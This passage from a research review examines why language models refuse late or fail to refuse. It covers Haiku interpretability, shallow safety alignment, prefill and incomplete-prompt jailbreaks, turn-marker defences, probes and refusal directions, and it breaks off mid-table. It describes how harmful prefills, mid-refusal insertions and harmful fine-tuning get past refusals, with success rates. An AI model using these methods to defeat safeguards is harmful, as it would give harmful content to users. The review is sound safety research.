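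The refusal changed sensibly when the researchers removed one part of its content, which wouldn't be expected if Haiku had memorised a stock refusal about weapons. That simpler explanation has some support, since Haiku refused the open request in very similar words. The pressure to be coherent seems to push a model to continue whatever a sentence has already begun, whether that is an answer or a refusal.

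A model doesn't always stick to a refusal, however. In Tian et al.'s study of further training on harmful examples, 52 of the 68 requests with an initial refusal probability between 0.6 and 0.9 still led to harmful content. Chen and Lindsey's explanation covers only the rest of a sentence, so a harmful answer could still begin in the next one. The harmful training may also weaken whatever normally sustains a refusal.

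The graph did not show why Haiku refused the spelled-out request in the first place. When the researchers worked backwards from the harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent activity the imitation failed to reproduce. Error nodes contribute to other points in the graph, but nothing leads into them, so they can't be traced back any further. Chen and Lindsey speculate that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a scrambled request for malware, where almost every point on the scrambled words was an error node.

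Chen and Lindsey also found that feature labels can mislead. One feature appeared from the published examples to be about making bombs, but it responded just as strongly to the bomb emoji and to a question about the slang meaning of "bomb". The main trace depends on telling "making a bomb" apart from "bomb", so similar labeling errors could weaken it. The interventions are some evidence that the distinction is real, because raising the two kinds of feature had very different effects.

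### Sentence boundaries in other models

The detailed evidence so far comes from one lightweight model and a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Slight changes to the puzzle, including one that replaced a single word, made Haiku likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request.

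Late recognition has a partial parallel in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used causal tracing, which alters a model's internal activity one place at a time to find where a behaviour starts. In the paper's examples, the signal that led to "I'm sorry" began at the word that named the harm, such as "hack" or "steal", and built up over the words that followed. Qwen read the harmful word in the user's request, while Haiku had to write the revealing phrase itself. One word may have been enough for Qwen, while Haiku needed a phrase, because "hack" and "steal" name harmful acts and "bomb" names only an object.

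In newer Qwen models, the boundary between the reasoning trace and the visible answer appears to matter. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) followed six of these models across it. Information about harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLP layers pushed only weakly towards refusal until the answer began, when the push jumped. As in Haiku, the models represented the harm before the strongest push to refuse. But the start of an answer is a much larger break than a full stop, and safety training probably concentrates on it, so this only indirectly supports the idea that sentences play a special role.

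The closest test is in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026), which compared complete harmful questions with versions that stopped mid-sentence, using models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. All the models produced harmful content more often when the question was unfinished. When they refused, they usually completed the sentence first, and they refused even later if the researchers discouraged them from ending the sentence.

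The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because "I can't help with that" is a complete sentence and would usually follow a full stop whatever was happening inside the model. The test also differs from the Haiku case because the user, not the model, had begun the sentence.

Kim and colleagues went further by changing the activity of individual neurons in two models with 4 billion parameters each. They selected neurons whose activity tended to rise at sentence-ending punctuation. Doubling that activity produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers than cutting it to a quarter. Quadrupling it reduced refusals again and produced unrelated text. Strengthening other neurons, which help keep a sentence going, increased the share of harmful answers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established a precise mechanism. Still, the experiments link ending a sentence to refusing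 in models from two other developers, with evidence beyond timing.

The wording of the unfinished question also mattered. Questions that broke off with a hint of correction led to fewer harmful answers than complete questions did. Kim and colleagues suggest that a corrective word interrupts the continuation and prompts the model to reassess the earlier text. "However" could have a similar effect when the model itself writes it, although in Haiku the harmful-request features were already active by then.

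Kim and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model to break off and refuse in the middle of harmful sentences, which should help if models refuse late only because they have never practised doing so. The model improved markedly on one kind of unfinished question used in training and barely changed on the others. It became slightly worse on most of the kinds left out of training. It also improved more on complete questions than on the unfinished ones it had practised.

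## Why safety training acts mostly on the first words

Haiku refused at the first full stop after it had recognised the request, but many models carry on past one full stop after another. Qi and colleagues put this down to shallow safety alignment, in which training changes the base model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. A model with deep safety alignment could also recover after a harmful start. ("Alignment" is the field's word for making a model behave as its developers intend. In this literature, an "aligned" model is usually just the chat model.)

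### A few words can make a base model refuse

Qi and colleagues first tested how much opening with a refusal reduces harmful answers from models without safety training. They gave their 330 harmful instructions to two base models, Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and wrote the first words of each answer themselves. The table shows how often the finished answers were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
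|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their answers started with a five-word refusal, the base models were almost as safe as the chat models. An apology alone helped less, presumably because an apology can also introduce an answer. Qi and colleagues point out that compliance seldom follows a refusal at the start of a text, and that a model would learn this pattern in pretraining.

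Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by raising the probability of a few opening words without changing how the base model continues from them. The experiment shows that this shortcut would work, but not that developers' training uses it.

### Comparing the two models token by token

To find out, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model using KL divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities differs from another:

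D(chat ‖ base) = sum over all tokens w of P_chat(w) × ln(P_chat(w) / P_base(w))

The divergence is zero if each token has the same probability under both models. In an invented example with two possible first tokens, the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.97 and "Sure" 0.03, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is 0.97 × ln(9.7) + 0.03 × ln(0.033), or about 2.10. If forty tokens later the chat model gives "However" a probability of 0.06 and the base model gives it 0.05, and both give the rest to one other token, the divergence is about 0.001.

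Qi and colleagues took the measurements along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to the 330 instructions. At each position, the two models being compared received the request and the harmful answer up to that point. With Llama and with Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so after those tokens the two models continued the harmful answer in much the same way. This bears directly on reversals, which happen when a harmful answer is already under way.

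The chat models' behaviour fits this. As the researchers prefilled more of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Shallow alignment would also explain why asking many times can work as a jailbreak. If only the first words prevent a harmful answer, repeated random sampling will eventually produce a response that doesn't open with a refusal and goes on to answer the request.

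Further training can remove this protection quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Before this training, the model gave especially low probabilities to the first few tokens of the harmful answers. It gave much higher probabilities to the later tokens, which suggests that it had no strong tendency to stop partway through one.

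A small divergence at each token can still mean a large change in how often a model refuses partway through an answer. Suppose the chance of starting a refusal at any given token of a harmful answer is 0.1% in the base model and 5% in the chat model. The divergence at that token is only about 0.15, which would look negligible on a graph beside 2.10. But if the chance is the same at each of forty tokens, the base model starts a refusal in about 4% of answers and the chat model in about 87%.

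Xu and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens early in an answer. After a ten-token harmful opening, Llama2-Chat corrected itself in time about four times as often as Vicuna, which shares its pretraining. After a fifty-token opening, Llama2-Chat rarely corrected itself in time. Its safety training therefore still seems to make a considerable difference at ten tokens, but "shallow" describes the model well from a few dozen tokens onward.

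### Why training rarely covers a harmful start

According to Qi and colleagues, safety training acts mostly on the first words because people rarely write harmful starts into example answers, and because a model that reliably refuses rarely produces them during reinforcement learning.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, states the second half of this explanation mathematically. In Young's model, each complete response has a harm score between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. For a response that has reached token t, the expected harm is the average score over all the ways the model might finish it. Young proves that training changes the probabilities at position t only to the extent that the choice of token there affects the expected harm.

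With just two possible tokens, the push that training gives to the choice between them is

push = p × (1 − p) × difference in expected harm

where p is the probability of one of the tokens. Suppose, as an invented case, that a model early in its training opens with "Sure" 40% of the time, that these answers have an average harm of 0.9, and that answers opening with "I" have none. The push on the first token is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.22. Later in a harmful answer, "However" has a probability of 0.02 and would reduce the expected harm from 0.9 to 0.3. The push there is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.012, and it counts only in the 40% of responses that began with "Sure", which leaves about 0.005. Once training has reduced "Sure" to 3%, the later push falls to about 0.0004. By teaching the model to refuse at the start, training has removed most of its own opportunities to teach a late refusal.

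In the extreme case, the first few tokens completely determine the harm score. Young calls the last token that affects the score the harm horizon, and proves that the training gradient is exactly zero for every token after it. Young concludes that more data or better optimisation cannot produce deep alignment unless developers change the training objective.

That conclusion is too strong for a model that sometimes turns back, because its later tokens affect the harm score. In the example, training's push on the later tokens was tiny but not zero. Even with no push, a model could still turn back, because it would keep whatever tendency to do so its base model had.

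All positions in a response share the same parameters, so training on the first words may also alter later ones. In an appendix to the same paper, Young predicts that these side effects won't make a model more likely than its base model to recover from a harmful start. Comparing Llama2-Chat with Vicuna tests this only roughly, because Vicuna isn't a base model. The gap between them at ten tokens counts against the prediction, unless the harm horizon lies further into the answer. The near-disappearance of timely corrections by fifty tokens fits the prediction. Llama-3-Instruct is harder to reconcile with the theory because it turned back almost every time in the same test. Meta may have trained it on something that Young's standard objective leaves out.

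If training acts wherever the outcome is decided, moving the decision later in the output should move the effect later too. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment, then a token that records its decision, then the reply. Its divergence from the untrained model was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and faded afterwards. Ordinary chat models write no separate assessment, so their first words determine whether they answer or refuse.

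### When the next word is already likely

Direct preference optimisation is a problem for the explanation that training rarely includes harmful starts, because it can train the model on pairs that set a complete harmful answer beside a refusal. The model then sees harmful text well past the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also covers this case.

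An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive consistency" for such a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. Their strict formal definition requires that, for any small number ε, there is a position in the response after which the base model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume that this holds for the refusals and the harmful answers used in safety training.

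Training changes a model little when the correct token is already probable. The loss at each position in an example answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient, which determines how far training moves each value, has size 1 − p for the correct token's logit.

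When given a harmful request, a base model might assign the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, so the gradient on that word's logit is 0.9. Later in the same refusal, after "I cannot help you", the next word might already have a probability of 0.95, so the gradient is only 0.05. Training therefore pushes eighteen times harder on the first word than on the later one.

The same arithmetic applies to the rejected answer in a preference pair, where training is meant to lower each word's probability. If the next word of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.95, the gradient on its logit is proportional to 0.05, so training has only a weak effect on the words that the model is most likely to write.

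Lyu and colleagues extend this from single logits to all of a model's parameters. They prove that, at late positions, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than

C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the logits can respond to a change in the parameters. If ε is 0.02, the gradient is less than a fifth of C. Each training step therefore barely moves the later probabilities, so the assumption still almost holds at the next step, and the argument repeats. By the end, the model has changed at the start of its responses and remains close to its base model further on. The proof requires a learning rate that is small enough for the number of steps, so it partly builds in the result that training stays gentle.

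The measured probabilities support only a weaker version of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each token in the responses. For both kinds of response, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where different words could express the same thing.

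That is a reasonable description of consistency, but it weakens the mathematical argument considerably. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the correct logit is 0.5, more than half of what the first word received in the example. With ε at 0.5, the bound equals C, so there is no reduction. Refusals also contain far more late tokens than early ones. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long, and Lyu and colleagues' limit on the combined effect of late tokens grows with the number of those tokens. The later words of a refusal could therefore receive a lot of training in total.

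In ordinary refusal examples, the later words all follow a refusal opening. Training on them can improve the wording of a refusal, but it gives the model no direct practice at starting one in the middle of a harmful answer. In supervised training, this gap in the examples, which Qi and colleagues describe, probably matters more for reversals than the size of the gradient. The work of Lyu and colleagues adds most when the training data does include harmful text.

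*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a more general cause. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that shape them receive gradients from many parts of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. This explanation would apply to anything a model learns from long texts, including mathematics, so it can't by itself explain why refusals in particular depend so much on the opening.

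### A refusal can be derailed too

If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, a refusal should be as persistent as a harmful answer. In the base models, five words of refusal were nearly always enough to make the model keep refusing. But this persistence depends on the text continuing to look like a refusal. Lyu and colleagues found that when harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it went on to produce harmful content more than 75% of the time.

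Shallow alignment alone doesn't predict this. If training protected only the first few tokens, the model would be vulnerable to a harmful opening, but here the opening was safe and the model could have been refusing for many tokens. The most recent text seems to have influenced the model more than the opening did. The number of protected tokens at the start of a response is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a model resists. Even a model the researchers had trained to recover from harmful openings was easier to derail in the middle of a refusal than at the start.

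As with prefills, the harmful text came from someone other than the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would go from a refusal to harmful content on its own. The experiment also used fairly small models from 2023 and 2024.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers had suspected for some time that the later stages of training change a model less than they appear to. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and it followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users.

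Lin and colleagues supported the hypothesis later that year by comparing base and aligned models token by token. The models' predictions differed mostly on stylistic words, including safety disclaimers, and differed less as a response went on. Lin and colleagues also got base models to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt and no further training.

Shallow safety alignment seems to be the same idea applied to refusals, but it is odd to count a refusal as style. Replacing "Sure" with "I" usually decides whether the user receives the harmful content. A difference of a few tokens can reflect a superficial change to the model and still have a large effect on its behavior.

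In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much a limited change to a model could achieve. They retrained only the output layer of Llama 2 base models, which turns the model's internal activity into a logit for each token. They trained it to reproduce the chat model's probabilities. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

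| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with Lin and colleagues' prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base model trained on Zhou and colleagues' examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with a new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the chat model's safety on this test but only about half of its improvement in mathematics. The modified model still answered the other questions, so it wasn't just refusing everything. Because an output layer can only use what the earlier layers have computed, the base model must already have represented harmful requests differently enough from other questions for a simple final step to tell them apart.

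The 1,000 examples made the model more harmful, presumably because they taught it to answer requests and seldom to refuse them. So the evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions from very little data doesn't necessarily apply to safety.

Chen and colleagues also measured where in a response the base and chat models differed. The differences were largest in the first ten or so tokens, where the new output layer removed nearly all of them. It removed less of the difference at later positions, which the researchers take as a sign of deeper changes. However, they tested openly harmful questions without any prefill, so the results don't show whether the new output layer would also have copied Llama2-Chat's ability to switch to a refusal after ten harmful tokens.

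Critics have objected that the superficial alignment hypothesis relies on terms too vague to test, such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program may use a pretrained model, and any extra training data, parameters or prompts count toward the program's length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that very short programs are enough for many difficult tasks when they can use a pretrained model.

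The results largely support it. Without help, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph of text, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Further improvement took larger programs. One smaller model needed around 6 gigabytes to reach its best score, but after its developers had finished training it, a program of about a kilobyte brought it close to its maximum.

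This also answers other researchers' objection that alignment can't be superficial because models keep improving with more training. A model can reach a good score with little information and still need much more to reach its best one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject Chen and colleagues' use of the output layer to test superficiality, because retraining that layer produced neither short programs nor high scores.

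Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and did not include refusing. "Superficial" in their sense describes how much information training adds, while "shallow" in Qi and colleagues' sense describes where in a response training has an effect. A rule such as "stop whenever the answer becomes harmful" takes very little information to state but would apply at every token. Safety training could therefore add little to a model and still affect more than the first few words.

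Recent work supports the hypothesis well for style and for refusing openly harmful questions. The support is weaker for reasoning, where Chen and colleagues found a clear gap and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports abilities that may go deeper than style.

### What pretraining already supplies

If safety training mostly brings out what a base model already has, base models should sometimes refuse harmful requests without being told to. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models and the chat models made from them on 100 harmful instructions, counting an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

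The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activity made them refuse over 88% of the harmful requests. In two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing it almost eliminated refusals, and a direction taken from the chat model also worked in the base model. In these two, safety training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

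Another possible explanation is that these base models had already absorbed some safety training indirectly. Both came out after ChatGPT, and their pretraining text may have included its refusals. Commenters on the post also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that a later Qwen model had learned partly from text written by its predecessor.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a better test because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the requests, but it did so briefly and bluntly, or claimed not to understand. Removing the refusal direction did not stop these refusals. So pretraining can produce refusals without ChatGPT text in the data, but in this model later training seems to have changed how refusing works as well as how often it happens. The model is also weak and sometimes repeated the instruction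 instead of answering, which may explain part of the difference.

Lindsey and colleagues offer a more detailed picture of what safety training might add. In their advertisement experiment, Haiku would advertise the household cleaners bleach and ammonia separately, but it refused to advertise them together when the researchers did not alter its features. Neither product name justifies a refusal by itself, so Haiku had to use a fact about the combination, which it had most likely learned in pretraining.

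The researchers' method also estimates how strongly features influence one another regardless of the prompt. They used these estimates to trace back from a feature for harmful requests to the features that activate it. Many of these represented particular dangers, such as hidden ways into a computer system, and responded mostly to the kind of text found in pretraining. The general harmful-request features responded mainly to conversations in which a user asks an assistant for something harmful.

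Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies many separate concepts of harm and that fine-tuning connects them to the general features that trigger a refusal. As further evidence, they report that networks trained to find features using only pretraining text found very few related to refusal. But such text contains few conversations in which an assistant refuses, and a feature that rarely activates is hard to find, which weakens this evidence. They did not trace the same connections in Haiku's base model, which would have shown more directly what fine-tuning added.

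Across 200 varied harmful requests, several dozen features consistently influenced Haiku's refusals, and these features fell loosely into groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is more complicated than a single boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

If this account is right, safety training does more than teach a model to write "I cannot" at the start. It also connects concepts of harm to a general harmful-request feature, and these connections can be useful anywhere in a response. In the word-puzzle case, such features became active partway through Haiku's answer. Safety training could therefore mostly change the first words a model writes and still leave it able to recognise harm much later.

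## What the model registers while it keeps complying

A model that keeps complying with a harmful request may have missed the harm in its own answer, or it may have registered the harm and continued anyway. The text looks the same either way. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference in nine open models and in Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers needed long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with harmful requests. They then collected its answers to four standard sets of such requests. The answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. The researchers prefilled the first part of each answer and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

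Without a prefill, the plotted open models refused nearly every request in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. After 25 prefilled tokens, they refused fewer than 10%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was among them, so the problem isn't confined to older models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

Google's Gemma-2-9b-it refused only 0.4% of the AdvBench requests after 500 harmful tokens. Yet when the researchers asked it to judge whether the text in its own turn was harmful, it flagged 99.2% of the same answers. Gemma could clearly recognise the harm when asked, but it is harder to establish what it registered without being prompted.

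### Why C2-Eval gave much higher scores

These rates are hard to reconcile with C2-Eval, in which Llama-3-Instruct turned back 96% of the time. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | C2-Eval | Deep-prefill test |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the harmful openings | Llama-family models | one fine-tuned GPT model |
| Text examined | next 32 tokens | next 50 tokens |
| What counts as turning back | any correction, as judged by GPT-4o | a refusal phrase, found by keyword |
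| Llama models | Llama2-Chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B | Llama2-Chat 7B, Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B |
| Qwen models | Qwen2, four sizes | Qwen2.5 7B |

The amount of text examined can't explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues looked at more text and still found fewer refusals.

The scoring probably explains part of the difference. GPT-4o counted warnings as well as refusals, and a search for phrases like "I cannot" would miss many warnings. On the stricter measure that Xu and colleagues also used, Llama2-Chat scored only 13% after 30 tokens, which is close to the new results. But warnings may not account for much of Llama-3-Instruct's score, which was already 96% after ten tokens, when there was little harmful text to warn about.

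Keyword scoring doesn't always produce low refusal rates, either. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) started Llama2-Chat's answers with a stock phrase that agreed to help and introduced a list of steps. When they applied fixed rules to the next 32 tokens, only 16% of the answers to AdvBench requests counted as harmful. The same phrase led to harmful answers 58% of the time on another set of requests, so the choice of requests matters a lot. That doesn't explain the low refusal rates in other tests on AdvBench, though, because Llama2-Chat was safest on that set.

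The model versions and the harmful text could still explain the difference. Llama2-Chat is the only model in both tests, but it would be surprising if Llama 3's ability to refuse after starting to comply had almost vanished in Llama 3.1, which Meta released three months later. The text seems the likelier main cause. Deng and colleagues' opening expressed agreement to help but contained no harmful content, whereas the fine-tuned GPT model's openings began a long and detailed answer. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that 100 to 200 tokens of generic or placeholder content were enough to make Claude continue. Settling the matter would require testing both sets of openings on the same models with the same scoring method.

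### Starting a new turn inside the answer

Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful answers, inserted the hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. On AdvBench, this raised Gemma-2-9b-it's refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens from 0.4% to 90.8%. The markers seldom made the model refuse harmless requests, with refusals in at most 0.6% of cases on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

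Shallow safety alignment would predict this result, because a model that has learned to refuse mainly in its first words gets another chance to refuse when it starts a new turn. The markers effectively convert a partial-turn prefill into a full-turn one, so the refusal that follows isn't strictly a reversal.

The new refusal probably depends partly on the harmful text the model has written, even if the model is also reacting to the user's request, which remains in its input. In a successful jailbreak, the model has already read the request and the markers once and complied. When the researchers inserted the markers again every 25 tokens, the average success rate of four jailbreak methods against Gemma-2-9b-it fell from 76.5% to 19.5%. The repeated checks also gave the model many more chances to refuse, which may explain part of the drop.

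The method was much less effective on some other models. The same jailbreaks still succeeded 60% of the time against Mistral's Ministral 8B, down from 98%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to the strength of each model's original safety training.

The researchers couldn't insert Claude's markers directly, so they added an extra message in the model's turn that contained only the word "assistant". Claude Sonnet 4 then refused at least 90% of the time at every depth, up to 2,500 tokens. Because the researchers couldn't see how Anthropic's software assembled the input, it isn't certain whether the markers or the added word caused the refusals.

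### Reading harm from internal activity

A model might register harm and still not refuse, even with the markers in place. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a model's internal activity. At a given token, this activity is a list of numbers h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, usually several thousand of them. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

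score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In a made-up example, the activity is just two numbers, 0.5 and 2, the weights are 1 and 3, and b is −4. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 3 − 4 = 2.5, so the probe gives a 92% probability that the text is harmful.

The researchers trained their probes on about 10,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless answers. Every 25 tokens, up to token 500, they inserted the turn markers and recorded the model's activity on one of them. The probes were right more than 99.5% of the time on answers they had not seen, in all the model families. A probe that always answered "harmless" would have been right two thirds of the time. Probes on the last token the model had written did much worse.

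Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, where refusals come straight after the markers, so the model learns to gather evidence of harm there. A simpler but incomplete explanation is that a marker is always the same, so any variation in its activity has to come from the earlier text. The last written token could be almost any word, and much of its activity will reflect that word and what might follow it. This explanation is incomplete because a line break is always the same too, yet in Llama 3.1 an inserted line break gave a much weaker signal than the markers did.

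The signal at the markers became clearer as the answer grew longer. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3.1's activity, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped before the answer began and then gradually separated. At the start, the model has only the request, which may not reveal its purpose. Each sentence of the answer adds evidence, and attention lets the marker draw on all of it. By contrast, the two groups overlapped more at the last written token as the answer grew.

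In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found a similar trend across conversations where a user works towards a harmful request over several messages. In three open models, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in later turns. They were usually harder to tell apart when the researchers removed the earlier turns, so the signal depended on those turns as well as the latest message. Husieva and Alvarez point out that users may also have stated their aims more openly in later messages.

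The probes' near-perfect accuracy may partly reflect where the training text came from. Zhang and colleagues say in the main text that both kinds of answer came from two public datasets, but in an appendix they say the harmful ones came from a jailbroken GPT model, the same source as the prefills in the main test. If the appendix is right, a probe could do well just by recognising that model's style.

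The jailbreak tests are a better check because each model wrote its own harmful answers. When a probe read the markers every 25 tokens, the four jailbreak methods succeeded against Gemma-2-9b-it only 2% of the time. The probe also flagged 0.4% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The probe must therefore detect more than one model's style or a few alarming words.

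Even a perfect probe would show only that researchers can detect harm from a model's activity, not that this information affects the model's next word. In a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, the probe caught nearly all the harmful text, but inserting the markers was less effective at making the model refuse. Some of what the probe detected was evidently not enough to change what the model wrote.

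A further problem with probing inserted markers is that the model may work out that the text is harmful only when it reaches a marker, and ordinary answers contain no markers. The probe therefore shows that the model can recognise the harm at that point, but not that it had already registered the harm while it was complying.

Zhang and colleagues also followed seven features linked to refusal through one harmful answer in Gemma 2. The features were barely active during the answer and rose sharply on the inserted markers. This suggests that little was pushing the model to refuse until the markers appeared, but it doesn't show whether the model had already detected the harm. The evidence comes from a single example, and the features came from a network trained on the base model.

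### Registering harm without refusing

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activity, as in the Haiku experiments. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Removing the refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But this direction could represent the harm in a request or only the tendency to refuse it.

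Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared activity at the last token of the user's request with activity at the last marker before the response. Harmful requests grouped together at the request's last token, including some that the model went on to answer. At the marker, requests grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests it accepted looked like harmless ones.

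Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position, using the same subtraction of averages that gives the refusal direction. They report that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction did not change it.

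This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer here and a word that models use to refuse. For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". Read literally, that answer means the model no longer regarded the request as harmful, but the direction may just have made negative words more likely. When a reader raised this ambiguity in the comments on the researchers' summary post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly.

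Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened a model's refusal signal but left its internal signal for harm largely unchanged. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. In both cases, the model complied with requests that it still registered as harmful.

The same may happen while a model writes its answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted separate harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of responses, then tested successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the results for Llama; Qwen's were similar.

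| How the jailbreak disguised the request | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the model to play a persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Reworded the request | suppressed | present | strong |
| Hid the request in computer code | suppressed | suppressed | weaker |

A model can miss the harm in a request but register it once its own answer makes it plain, as Haiku did with the word puzzle. Haiku then refused, but these models kept answering. With the code disguise, they seem to have missed much of the harm even while writing the answer.

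Surprisingly, the refusal signal was also strong in answers that never refused. Chua and colleagues think it came too late to change an answer already under way. They didn't test this by strengthening or weakening the signal at that stage, so the delay is only one possible explanation. They also measured each group of answers at the token where the signal peaked, which may have made it look stronger than it usually was.

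These results may still be consistent with the poor performance of Zhang and colleagues' probes on the last written token, because harm could be easy to detect somewhere in a stretch of text without being easy to detect at every token. Those probes had to classify single, arbitrary tokens. Chua and colleagues averaged over 32 tokens to find their directions, which cancels out much of the word-to-word variation, and then looked at the peaks.

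### Attention heads that favour continuing or refusing

Deng and colleagues looked for the attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, that affect whether a harmful answer continues. They put a stock phrase agreeing to help either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's turn, where it served as a short prefill. Llama2-Chat never gave a harmful answer when the phrase was in the user's message, but it sometimes continued the phrase when it was a prefill.

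To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers copied the activity of one head at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Their published formula doesn't match this procedure, because it would give the highest score to a head that made no difference. The evidence that they selected the right heads therefore depends on what happened when they altered those heads.

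Researchers set the activity of each selected attention head to zero. They called the head a safety head if harmful answers became more common, and a continuation head if they became less common. They then removed or strengthened three heads of each kind together. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama2-Chat on three sets of requests.

| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
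|---|---|---|---|
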